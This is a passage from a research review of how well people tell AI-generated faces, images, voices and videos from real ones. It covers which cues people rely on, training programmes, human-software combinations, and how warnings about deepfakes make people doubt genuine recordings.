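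More time to look doesn't obviously make up for the missing context. Ivory and colleagues' participants saw each face for less than three seconds and got 65.5% right, about the same as Tan and colleagues' participants, who had no such limit. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the fastest fifth of answers were 72% correct and the slowest fifth 61%. Hard images probably take longer to judge, so this doesn't mean that looking longer makes people worse, but it gives no sign that looking longer helps them judge a difficult image.

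Generators also improve while researchers are collecting and publishing their results. Kim and Kim describe their study as a snapshot of the models available in July 2025, but finished testing people in January 2026. Ivory and colleagues published in June 2026 but took their synthetic faces and voices from earlier studies. Published detection rates therefore probably overstate how well people detect output from the newest generators. They may still be accurate for much of what people encounter, because older, weaker generators stay in use after better ones arrive.

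## Which cues do people rely on, and why do they fail?

People who barely beat chance at spotting synthetic media usually still look for cues, such as an odd finger, a nonsensical shop sign or a voice that never stops for breath. These cues worked well when generators often made such mistakes. A cue can fail because generators no longer make the mistake, or because people overlook it or take it to mean the opposite.

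### Kinds of cue

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) sorts the flaws in AI-generated pictures of people into five categories. Anatomical flaws include extra fingers, an overlong neck or teeth that merge with the mouth. Functional flaws include slack guitar strings, a backpack strap that melts into a jacket or gibberish text on a shirt. Some pictures violate the laws of physics, with shadows that fall in different directions or a reflection that faces the wrong way. Others have a telltale style, such as waxy skin or the dramatic look of a film still. Others are socially or culturally implausible, such as a picture of mourners in swimsuits at a funeral.

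Some signs that an image is synthetic are better evidence than others. A fish-eye lens bends straight lines in genuine photographs, and photographers often retouch portraits until the skin looks waxy. A sixth finger is much harder to explain in a genuine photograph.

For voices, Ivory and colleagues asked about eight cues that listeners in earlier research reported using. These included intonation (which words the speaker stresses, and with what emotion), breaths between words, pauses, pace and background noise. A listener might suspect a voice that sounds cheerful during a sad sentence, or one with no audible breaths during a long sentence.

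### Popular cues and useful ones

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, from the 1950s, separates two properties of a cue. Its validity is how well it predicts the truth, and its utilisation is how much it influences people's judgments. A viewer can't see an image's origin directly, so she judges it through cues, as if through a lens. She will judge badly if she relies on cues with low validity, ignores cues with high validity or takes a valid cue to mean the opposite of what it indicates.

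Kamali and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how well the cues people commonly use match the flaws in synthetic images. More than 50,000 people took part on a public website in 2024. In the main phase, they tried to tell 450 synthetic images, made with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, from 149 real photographs. They also left 34,675 optional comments explaining why they thought an image was AI-generated. The researchers used a language model to group the comments by theme, and searched 218 of the harder images for flaws themselves.

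| Kind of flaw | Harder images that contained it | Comments that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and lettering | 59% | 21% |
| Anatomy | 51% | 61% |
| Surface style | 39% | 30% |
| Physics | 9% | 15% |
| Social implausibility | 6% | 4% |

Flaws in objects and lettering were the most common, but participants mentioned anatomy about three times as often. The mismatch is probably smaller than it looks, because the comments covered all the images, while the researchers looked for flaws only in images that people judged correctly less than 80% of the time. The easier images may have contained more mangled hands. The table also doesn't show how valid each cue is, since that depends on how often real photographs have the same oddity.

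The evidence that people overlook flawed objects is better. After the first five images, the website showed each picture for a randomly chosen length of time. Accuracy on synthetic images rose from 72% after one second to 82% after 20 seconds. Unlimited time improved accuracy most for images with flawed objects or lettering, by 18%, compared with 11% for images with anatomical or stylistic flaws. Kamali and colleagues point out that flawed objects are often away from the main subject, and that viewers may need to know what an object should look like to notice the flaw.

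Slower answers were less accurate in Tan and colleagues' experiment, but participants chose how long to look. When Kamali and colleagues set the viewing time, looking longer improved accuracy, at least with images from 2024 that still had detectable flaws.

Viewers could be more certain that an image was synthetic than that it was real. They answered correctly 99% of the time for the most obvious synthetic images, but their accuracy on real photographs never exceeded 92%. One anatomically impossible hand can almost prove that an image is synthetic, whereas a photograph rarely contains anything that proves a camera took it.

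Ivory and colleagues compared utilisation and validity more directly. After judging all the faces or voices, participants rated how much they had used each cue, from 1 to 5. The highest-rated cues were image quality (4.40) for faces, and pace (4.15) and intonation (4.13) for voices. Ratings of these three cues did not predict accuracy, though people who said they relied more on intonation answered "real" more often. People who said they paid more attention to smooth skin were more accurate on faces, and those who said they paid more attention to breathing were more accurate on voices.

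The result for smooth skin is fairly convincing (p = 0.004). The result for breathing is weaker (p = 0.016), because the researchers tested each of 16 cues in two ways, and one or two of the 32 tests should give a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

Ivory and colleagues suggest that people listen for intonation because older text-to-speech voices often sounded flat. Many people also treat an accent as a strong sign of a human speaker, because they assume AI can't produce a convincing one. Both habits are based on what earlier generators could do.

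### When hands stop giving images away

A simple example shows how quickly a good cue can lose its value. Suppose that hands look wrong in 40% of synthetic images and in 2% of real ones, where motion blur or interlocked fingers might cause the confusion. Generators then improve until hands look wrong in only 3% of synthetic images, while cameras stay the same. (These figures are invented.)

| | Before | After |
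|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images with flawed hands | 40% | 3% |
| Real images with flawed-looking hands | 2% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flawed hand | 20 | 1.5 |
| Likelihood ratio of well-formed hands | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Share correct from hands alone, in a half-real set | 69% | 50.5% |

In a feed where one image in ten is synthetic, a flawed hand would once have raised the probability that an image was synthetic from 10% to 69%, but now raises it to only 14%. Well-formed hands used to lower the probability from 10% to about 6% and now leave it almost unchanged.

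Well-formed hands were never strong evidence that an image was real, since 60% of the earlier synthetic images had them too. Someone who learned that AI can't draw hands might still have taken good hands as a sign of a real photograph. If she still accepts every image with well-formed hands, she will now accept 97% of the synthetic images she sees. If she rejects every image with a flawed hand, and half the images she sees are real, two in five of the images she rejects will be real.

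### Why the errors disappear

Developers and users have most reason to remove the errors they can see. Some image generators are also trained in a way that removes detectable errors. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two competing programs, one that makes images and one that classifies images as real or fake. As Ivory and Nightingale explain in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness in Synthetic Faces* (2026), training penalises the first program whenever the second correctly identifies a fake. Training therefore pushes the first program to reduce any difference the second can detect.

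Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs. They learn to recover images from random noise and don't need an opponent, but their developers still compete on how good the results look. Public rankings such as GenAI Arena combine automated tests with human ratings, so a model that draws illegible signs is at a disadvantage. According to *What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025), OpenAI's 4o image model could already produce coherent text and correct shadows and reflections.

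Users then choose among the results. Kamali and colleagues generated more than 3,000 images and selected 450 for their experiment. When they used Stable Diffusion, they also had software redraw faulty hands and faces, and added imperfections such as wrinkles.

To measure how much selecting images affects detection, researchers took 39 of the images they had selected, generated at least 11 more from each prompt, and kept them all. The selected images were harder to detect than 84% of the new ones. When people had originally detected a selected image only 30 to 50% of the time, they detected the new images from the same prompt about 31 percentage points more often. Part of this gap arises from comparing unusually successful images with ordinary ones, though forgers also select their images.

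This selection removes only the errors that somebody notices. Generated images can therefore still differ from photographs in ways that don't look like mistakes, and people may even prefer some of those differences.

### Faces that look more human than human ones

In 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid published an experiment in which 315 people sorted real faces from faces made by the image generator StyleGAN2. They were right 48.2% of the time, about what guessing would produce. In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Miller, Steward and colleagues reanalysed the answers by race and found that participants had judged 69.5% of White AI faces to be human, but only 52.2% of photographs of White people. For faces of other races, the figures were almost equal, at 50.5% and 51.3%.

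Miller and colleagues repeated the test with the White faces and 124 White Americans. Participants again judged more of the AI faces to be human (65.9%) than the real ones (51.1%). Their d′ was −0.49, so they were picking up on a real difference but misreading it, as Kramer and colleagues' participants did.

The researchers base their explanation on face-space theory, in which people represent each face by how it differs from an average face. Faces near the average tend to look familiar and attractive but are hard to remember, because so many others resemble them. A GAN tends to reproduce the most common features of its training images, so its faces should cluster near the average. About 69% of StyleGAN2's training faces were White, which might be why its White faces were especially convincing.

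Another 610 people each rated the faces on one of 14 qualities, without knowing that any were synthetic. They rated the AI faces as more average, familiar and attractive, and less memorable, than the real ones. Miller and colleagues then used the lens model to compare how each quality differed between real and AI faces with how it affected the first group's judgments.

The AI faces were better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the human faces, and people wrongly took all three qualities as signs of a human face. Proportions had by far the largest effect. Attractiveness, symmetry and consistent lighting helped people judge correctly, but not enough to offset these errors. Averageness also differed between AI and human faces, but people didn't use it as a cue. It seems to have misled them through the qualities that go with it.

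A program trained on the 14 ratings identified 94% of the faces correctly. Human viewers had therefore together perceived enough to tell the faces apart, though no single rater supplied all the information and the program was used on faces from only one generator.

Smooth skin was one of the strongest influences on people's answers in this experiment, but it did not significantly help them. In Ivory and colleagues' experiment with Firefly faces, people who relied on it did better. A cue's validity can therefore depend on which generator made the image, and viewers usually don't know which one it was.

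People who mistook more AI faces for human ones also tended to be more confident in their judgments of AI faces (r = 0.39). This would be expected if they perceived a real difference between the two but took the signs of an AI face for signs of a human one, because perceiving the difference more clearly would make them more confident in the wrong answer.

Later research supports only parts of the explanation. Sulimani and colleagues' participants tended to pick AI faces as ones they had seen before, which fits the idea that such faces feel familiar. *Too good to be true* used face-recognition software and found that AI faces are closer to the centre of face-space, where faces are more average. People with exceptional face recognition were more likely to judge a central face to be AI-generated, but ordinary viewers were not. The result for ordinary viewers agrees with Miller and colleagues'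 finding that most people don't use averageness as a cue.

Ivory and Nightingale measured averageness from the positions of 478 points on each of 1,200 faces. Both StyleGAN2 and Firefly faces were roughly half a standard deviation more average than real ones. But averageness did not significantly affect accuracy in any combination of face source, race and gender, so they conclude that it has little influence on perceived realism.

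Their results don't rule out a small effect. In all eight groups of StyleGAN2 faces, accuracy fell as averageness rose, by an average of about three percentage points per standard deviation. None of these trends was significant alone, but all were in the direction Miller and colleagues would predict. Face shape also doesn't capture skin, lighting or expression, which may affect how average a face looks.

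### Do newer generators have the same effect?

Ivory and colleagues found no hyperrealism with Firefly, a diffusion model, and their participants rated its faces as slightly more distinctive than real ones. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* reports that *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* also found diffusion faces less photorealistic, although people trusted them more than real faces. The Firefly faces in both experiments came from the same research team, so the two experiments aren't independent tests of newer generators.

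Kramer and colleagues found hyperrealism in their adjusted ChatGPT faces, so the effect isn't limited to GANs. It may depend on the generator, how researchers prepare the images and which photographs they use for comparison.

People can also judge AI-generated images to be real more often than photographs when the pictures contain no people. In April 2025, Högemann and colleagues showed 104 adults 25 photographs and 25 AI-generated images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Participants called 87% of the images from the generator Kolors synthetic, but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev, compared with 41% of the real photographs. The d′ for FLUX.1-dev is about −0.3. As with Miller and colleagues' faces, confidence was misleading, and participants were less likely to be right about a FLUX.1-dev image when they felt surer. But the study used only five images per generator, so one or two exceptionally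 convincing ones could account for much of this.

For voices, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found no such effect, and neither did Ivory and colleagues. By contrast, *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors* reports that people tended to rate unlabelled AI voices as human in AI-generated mindfulness exercises. The paper suggests that a calm synthetic voice may sound more human when the task calls for calm.

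### What people say and where they look

Högemann and colleagues also collected 511 comments explaining why participants thought the AI-generated images were synthetic. These contained 576 remarks, of which 190 concerned surface style, mostly texture. Another 178 concerned things that made no sense in the scene, particularly plants and furniture. Physics and geometry accounted for about 80 remarks each. In 48 cases, people mentioned only a general impression or feeling.

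Comments on images from FLUX.1-dev rarely mentioned classic errors. People wrote that lanes looked "too clean" or that everything was "perfectly aligned", and one said the image caused a headache. Högemann and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on instinct as obvious errors disappear. These images drew only 35 comments, partly because so few participants called them synthetic. If people commented only when they answered "AI", they explained about 23% of those answers for FLUX.1-dev and 29% for the other generators.

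"Too perfect" has some support as a cue for faces. The psychologist Amy Dawel, one of Miller's co-authors, says in Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not* that "what's too right" gives away the most advanced AI faces. The cue is riskier for scenery. Högemann and colleagues took their real photographs from Unsplash and Pixabay, two free stock photo sites, and stock photographs are often carefully composed and edited. Some of the 41% that people rejected may also have looked too perfect.

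Comments also can't explain most of the relevant errors, because Högemann and colleagues and Kamali and colleagues asked people why they thought an image was synthetic, not why they accepted one as real. Someone fooled by a fake therefore had no reason to comment. Kamali and colleagues cite an earlier deepfake study in which participants noticed artifacts but rarely connected them with manipulation, so a viewer may see a flaw and still answer "real".

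Eye tracking can record where people look without relying on their explanations. Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, reviewed 23 studies of text, images and video (778 participants) and found no consistent pattern. People sometimes inspected AI-generated material more closely than human-made material and sometimes paid less attention to the parts relevant to their task. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment in which viewers explored manipulated pictures of natural scenes less widely than untouched ones, but that result may not apply to faces.

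Where the evidence allowed an interpretation, longer looks were more often associated with difficulty, uncertainty or checking than with liking. People struggled to identify realistic synthetic media even when they inspected it closely. Resulbegoviq and colleagues warn that the same eye movements can reflect different thoughts. A viewer who stares at a hand may have found a flaw, may be puzzled by the hand, or may be deciding that such a realistic hand must belong to a real person.

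## Can training, talent or machine assistance improve detection?

Training might help if people fail because they look for the wrong cues or misread the right ones. Most training programmes teach people to spot artifacts, but two recent ones teach them to judge from a face's overall appearance whether it is real or synthetic. A useful programme has to raise d′, not just make people more suspicious.

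### Teaching people to look for errors

In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) had 184 people judge 32 faces, half of them synthetic. Halfway through, 95 of them learned to inspect a face region by region for flaws such as mismatched earrings or glasses that merge into the skin, while the others were offered a coffee break.

Training raised the group's accuracy on synthetic faces from 57% to 79% but lowered it on real faces from 78% to 63%. Their overall accuracy rose from 67% to 71%, while the group that took the break barely changed. In a feed where only one face in ten is synthetic, the trained group's overall accuracy would fall from 76% to 65% at the same rates.

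Much of the change was therefore in bias, but people also seem to have become better at telling some synthetic faces from real ones. Half of the synthetic faces came from a generator based on StyleGAN2 and half from a diffusion model. After training, people caught 63% of the StyleGAN2 faces, up from 25%, and 95% of the diffusion faces, up from 89%. d′, which also accounts for false alarms on real faces, rose from 0.10 to 0.67 for StyleGAN2 and stayed at 1.98 for the diffusion model. Each of these figures is based on only four images, but the untrained group found the later StyleGAN2 faces just as hard as the earlier ones, so the improvement probably wasn't due to easier images.

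Gray and colleagues gave a shorter lesson of about five minutes, using faces from the newer StyleGAN3. Participants saw six synthetic faces with the errors pointed out, then practised with feedback. The researchers taught both ordinary participants and super-recognisers, who score far above average on face recognition tests, and compared them with similar people who had no lesson.

| Group | d′ without training | d′ with training | c without training | c with training |
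|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehman and colleagues' participants | 0.94 | 1.15 | +0.30 | −0.24 |
| Gray and colleagues' ordinary participants | −0.49 | −0.07 | +0.34 | 0.00 |
| Gray and colleagues' super-recognisers | 0.02 | 0.74 | +0.32 | −0.02 |

The values for Rehman and colleagues come from applying the usual formulas to the trained group's averages before and after the lesson.

Gray and colleagues' lesson raised ordinary participants from below chance to chance. Super-recognisers improved, catching 64% of fakes with training compared with 41% without. Working backwards from the averages, they wrongly rejected about 37% of real faces in both conditions. Their c, which measures bias towards one answer, therefore fell because they caught more fakes, not because they had become more suspicious of real faces.

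A second experiment ruled out suspicion as an explanation by showing participants a real and a synthetic face side by side and asking which was synthetic. Trained super-recognisers chose correctly 64% of the time, compared with 54% for untrained ones. Ordinary participants chose correctly 48% of the time with training and 42% without, so training helped them but did not raise their accuracy above chance.

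Training people to look for artifacts also depends on the images having visible artifacts. Gray and colleagues point to two earlier studies of morphs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use the same identity document. Training helped when the morphs had blurred hair and jawlines, but not when researchers had removed those flaws and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as smooth skin.

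*Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of altered faces and imitated voices, published up to December 2023. Some interventions improved detection and others didn't. Only two of the experiments measured performance both before and after an intervention, six had no control group or condition, and none tested people again later. The studies measured detection in too many different ways for the review to pool their results. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites another study by Somoray and Miller, in which teaching people detection strategies produced small improvements at best.

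Experience with AI may help. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) reports that people with more AI experience made fewer errors on fake videos and more often called them "definitely computer generated". But like a hit rate, this result covers only the fakes, and these people might also have been more likely to say this about real videos.

### Teaching people to judge the whole face

In June 2026, PNAS published a more promising result. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) trained 45 people without pointing out any errors. Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, describes six blocks of 96 trials in which participants learned whether each face was human or AI-generated and rated its general appearance. The ratings covered symmetry, proportion, attractiveness, expressiveness, distinctiveness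 and memorability. Nobody told participants how these qualities differed between human and AI faces.

In *People can learn to spot AI faces*, Dawel, Mah and colleagues tested participants before and after training, using faces that weren't in the training. In one test, participants had to pick the AI face out of three, so guessing would score 33%. The average score rose from 40% to 80%. Everyone improved at detecting AI faces, and several people came close to 100%.

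Greater suspicion can't explain this improvement, because every set contained exactly one AI face. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, 40% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2 and 80% to about 1.7. Gray and colleagues' ordinary participants improved much less with faces from the same generator, StyleGAN3. But they trained for only five minutes, compared with about an hour here, so the extra practice may explain part of the difference.

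A separate control study, in which people took the test twice, ruled out practice with the test as the explanation. A team in Canada got equally strong results, and the training worked as well online as in person. People's confidence in their answers matched their accuracy only after training.

The approach makes sense given Miller and colleagues' earlier finding that people could perceive that AI faces were better proportioned and less memorable than real ones, but took these qualities as signs of a human face. They needed to learn what their impressions meant, which may be easier than learning to see something new. People can also form general impressions of every face, whereas many synthetic faces have no visible error. A forger who discards every face with a malformed ear may still keep the typical-looking ones, because they look the most human to an untrained eye.

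It is less clear whether rating the faces made the difference. Participants also saw hundreds of correctly labelled examples and might have learned from those alone. The researchers write "we speculate" when they credit attention to general impressions. Comparing their participants with people who saw the same labelled faces without rating them would help settle this.

Another programme, DISCERN-AI, tells people which impressions to trust. According to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), participants first learn that well-proportioned, familiar faces are more likely to be synthetic and memorable ones more likely to be real. They then learn to use cues that people often overlook, such as a highly polished image, and to ignore smooth skin and smiles. The training takes 15 to 20 minutes and includes practice with examples.

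*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments on the programme, with 661 people and faces from StyleGAN2. Participants scored below chance without the training and above chance after it. They caught more fakes and wrongly rejected fewer real faces, so their sensitivity improved. In two of the experiments, people who took a shortened version of the training still scored above chance 20 days later. Dawel and colleagues have not yet shown that the gains from their own training last.

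### What if a generator makes less typical faces?

Dawel and colleagues hope that training people on general impressions will stay useful for longer than training them on artifacts, because they consider the bias towards typical faces inherent to generative AI. But users can reduce that bias. StyleGAN2 can already produce more varied faces, though with more artifacts, and a forger can generate many of them and discard the flawed ones. Users can also ask for a crooked nose or an odd expression if the generator takes written instructions.

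Some of the lessons may already fail for faces made with Firefly. Ivory and colleagues' participants rated Firefly faces as slightly more distinctive than real ones, so the lesson that distinctive faces are usually human would mislead people. DISCERN-AI teaches people to ignore smooth skin, but people who said they paid attention to it did better with Firefly faces.

The method could still work if trainers replaced the examples whenever a new generator appeared and the new faces still differed from real ones in some way people can perceive. Viewers would also need to know which lesson to apply, but profile pictures aren't labeled with the generator that made them. Neither Dawel and colleagues' training nor DISCERN-AI has yet been shown to work on faces from a generator not used in the training.

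### Does a talent for faces help?

Super-recognisers have a limited advantage. In Gray and colleagues' study, untrained super-recognisers performed at chance, while ordinary participants performed below it. The lesson on artifacts helped both groups by a similar amount. The researchers infer that super-recognisers weren't already relying on artifacts, because the lesson would then have helped them less. *Too good to be true* suggests that they pick up on how average a face looks.

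Of that study's 125 participants, 36 were super-recognisers, according to the Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026). *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the super-recognisers were slightly better than others at telling AI faces from real ones. Combining the answers of eight super-recognisers raised accuracy further, but combining those of ordinary viewers didn't help.

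A group isn't always more accurate than its members. If nine people are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 73% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time. Combining answers cancels out random mistakes, but it amplifies mistakes that most people share, such as assuming that a typical-looking face is real.

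### Combining people and software

People and software might make up for each other's weaknesses if they make different mistakes. *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* tested this with face-swapped videos from two collections, one of YouTube clips and the other of phone recordings of people doing everyday things at home. About six people judged each video. The researchers averaged their ratings, giving more weight to people who did well on other videos. They combined the ratings from 95 software detectors in the same way, then averaged the two results.

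| Who judged | Correct on YouTube clips | Correct on phone recordings |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One detector, on average | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Adding software improved accuracy on the YouTube clips but made no meaningful difference on the phone recordings, where the detectors did little better than chance. Most of the gain on those recordings came from asking several people instead of one.

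The researchers also counted confident errors, in which the estimated probability of a fake was more than 0.7 away from the truth. Individuals made such errors 17% to 19% of the time and groups of people 1% to 2% of the time, while people and software together made none. But averaging can remove a confident error without correcting it. Suppose people put the probability at 0.2 for a video that is fake, and the software puts it at 0.5. The average is 0.35, which is still wrong but no longer counts as a confident error. That could be useful to a newsroom that sends uncertain cases to an expert, even though the software didn't detect the fake.

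No video produced a confident error from both people and detectors, and the researchers take this as evidence that people and detectors make independent mistakes. But such errors were so rare that one would expect no overlap by chance. On the phone recordings, the group of people made eight and the detectors made seven. The type of error is more informative, because people's eight were all fakes they took for real, while the detectors' seven were all real videos they took for fakes.

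How much to rely on software depends on the material. The University of Florida (2026) reports that programs identified deepfake faces in still pictures with up to 97% accuracy, while people did no better than chance. With videos, the programs did no better than chance, and people were right about two-thirds of the time. People may also struggle with newer videos. In *DF26* (2026), an estimated 118 student volunteers correctly identified 76% of the real videos in a new collection but only 53% of the fakes, which gives a d′ of about 0.8.

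Showing people the software's verdict is riskier than averaging separate judgments, because a wrong verdict can lead someone to change a right answer. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports two online studies with 15,016 participants. Seeing a leading model's prediction made people more accurate overall, but wrong predictions sometimes made them less accurate. Viewers have little way of knowing when to overrule a detector, since it can't really explain its decisions. Dawel and colleagues note that just converting an image to another file type can fool some detectors. Committing to an answer before seeing the software's would probably be safer.

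Everyday conditions may reduce these gains. In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva found that people were worse at detecting deepfake videos when fakes were rare, when the videos were brief or of low quality, and when viewers were distracted. In the experiments by Rehman and colleagues and by Gray and colleagues, half of the faces were synthetic and judging them was the participants' only task. Someone scrolling through a feed would first have to remember to use the training.

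## Does suspicion spread to genuine recordings?

People who can no longer tell real recordings from synthetic ones might keep believing what they see or start to doubt all of it, and there is evidence for both. Most people seem to believe a recording until something makes them suspicious, and then they doubt genuine recordings as well as fakes.

### Believing by default

According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory (2014), people accept information as true unless they have a reason to suspect deception. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) explain in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* that that reason can come from the information itself, its source or the surrounding situation.

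People leaned towards answering "real" in several detection tests, which fits this theory. This is striking because asking people to look for fakes already gives them a reason for suspicion. People can even mistake a video for real on a platform devoted to AI video. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes a comment on OpenAI's video platform Sora: "Genuinely forgot I was watching Sora and thought this was real." Other users doubted that the people around them were real, and one was "convinced all of these comments are bots". Selected comments can't show how common either reaction is.

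A deepfake can also leave people unsure rather than deceived. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 British adults a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Some saw a clip of 4 or 26 seconds, and others saw the full video, which reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele was impersonating Obama. When asked whether Obama had ever used the insult, 16% of all participants said yes and 33% said they didn't know. About 36% of those who saw a short clip were unsure, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video.

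Unsure participants also trusted news on social media less afterwards, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier trust. But the effect on average trust was tiny. The short clips made about 8.5 more people in every 100 unsure, and being unsure went with a drop of 0.175 in trust, on a question with four answers from "not at all" to "a great deal". Multiplying the two gives an average drop of about 0.015. Nobody watched a genuine video, so the experiment didn't test whether deepfakes make people doubt real ones.

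### What warnings do

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested this more directly by placing text above some videos to warn viewers that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. They did not say that the video itself was fake.

In their first study, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils before conventional cancer treatment. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. They then rated how far they agreed that the video was fake, from −3 to 3. The warning raised the average rating by 0.50 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real recording. Participants couldn't tell the two apart with or without the warning.

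The second study used a genuine 2002 clip of the Republican politician Mitt Romney promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, an unusual position in his party. Among 1,925 participants, the warning raised the share who thought the clip was fake from 24% to 35%. The warning also made participants 14 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that Romney had at some point supported access to abortion.

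Both results fit the prediction that expecting fakes shifts response bias more than sensitivity. The first study gave viewers very little to detect, because the software had put the actor's own face back onto him. This made it hard for a warning to improve detection, but the study is still a reasonable model of media without visible errors. The warning also appeared right above the video, and its effect might fade by the time people see their next clip, but people who follow the news may see many such warnings.

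Some information may do better. A researcher on another study writes in The Conway Daily Sun that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. Greater suspicion could explain some of this improvement, since the warning in Ternovski and colleagues' first study also made people more likely to call the deepfake fake. The reveal in Vaccari and Chadwick's study reduced uncertainty, perhaps because it told viewers which video was fake instead of warning them that any video might be.

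People may not need a warning to become suspicious. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 100 participants clearly disclosed AI-generated videos and the others human-made videos. Everyone then watched human-made videos. Those who had started with AI videos doubted the later ones more and were less confident in their judgments. Their doubt may be reasonable, since someone who has just watched a run of synthetic clips has some reason to expect another. That expectation would be wrong here only because the experimenters had switched to human-made videos.

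Doubting a genuine picture may also lower people's opinion of its publisher. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many who saw the real photograph believed it was synthetic. Demand for the outlet's newsletter and its perceived quality were both about 10 percentage points lower among people who thought the image was AI-generated, even when it was authentic. The researchers conclude that beliefs drive behaviour, but they could assign only the pictures, so people who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to assume that it used AI.

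Suspicion may change how people watch. In the eye-tracking study *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), viewers' eye movements depended on whether they judged a video to be real, not on whether it was real. The paper suggests that viewers who suspect a video is fake look for anomalies to confirm their suspicion. A viewer who looks for anomalies in a genuine video may well find some, since cameras also produce blur and strange reflections.

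Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* reports that people now find deepfakes less credible than they did a few years ago, and attributes the change to useful scepticism. That scepticism is useful only if people still find genuine videos as credible as they did before.

### What suspicion costs

The trusting and suspicious viewers from the start of this report were equally good at telling real clips from synthetic ones. Suppose each now sees 1,000 items, 100 of them synthetic. The table also includes a viewer who believes everything.

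| | Believes everything | Trusting viewer | Suspicious viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic items caught | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Synthetic items accepted | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Real items rejected | 0 | 180 | 540 |
| Real items accepted | 900 | 720 | 360 |
| Share of accepted items that are synthetic | 10% | 7.7% | 5.3% |

The suspicious viewer catches 40 more synthetic items than the trusting viewer, but she also rejects 360 more real ones, which is half of the real items the trusting viewer accepts. The items she accepts include only a slightly smaller share of fakes. Her suspicion is worth it only if believing a fake does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting something real. That could be true of a phone call asking for a bank transfer, but it is much less likely for footage from a flood.

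Believing everything gives the most correct answers of the three, 900 out of 1,000. Belief is a sensible starting point when fakes are rare and hard to see, though truth-default theory can make people sound gullible. But believing everything catches no fakes, including the few that could do serious damage.

Rejecting a real recording can also do serious damage. Ternovski and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania woman accused of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping in order to get them thrown off their squad. Video forensics experts later found no evidence of manipulation in the footage. The police officer who arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye".

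A viewer's unaided judgment that an item is synthetic may be very weak evidence. If she is right 54% of the time about both real and synthetic items, she is only about 1.17 times as likely to answer "synthetic" for a synthetic item as for a real one (a likelihood ratio of 0.54/0.46). Among 100 synthetic and 900 real items, she would label 54 of the synthetic items and 414 of the real ones as synthetic.

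| Accuracy on both kinds of item | Synthetic items called synthetic | Real items called synthetic | Probability of synthetic after that answer | Probability of synthetic after "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 54 | 414 | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 1.2% |

The probability that the item was synthetic was 10% before she looked, and her answer barely changes it. Raising it above 50% would take 14 such viewers who all answered "synthetic" and whose errors were independent. Even a viewer who is right 90% of the time would be wrong about half of the items she called synthetic. Her "real" answers would be much more useful, because only about one in 80 of the items she accepted would be synthetic.

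### How much online media is synthetic?

These calculations assume that one item in ten is synthetic, but nobody knows the true figure. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported in October 2026 that Hany Farid, co-author of the 2022 experiment on faces, estimates that half of widely viewed internet content is fake.

The trusting viewer is more accurate when fewer than half of the items are synthetic, and the suspicious viewer is more accurate when more than half are. At half, which is Farid's estimate, the two are equally accurate.

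But the estimate is an expert's judgment, not a measured base rate. "Fake" could include staged videos and old footage with new captions, neither of which needs AI. "Widely viewed" videos are also a small and unusual part of online content. A few popular AI videos could make up a large share of views while most uploads still came from cameras.

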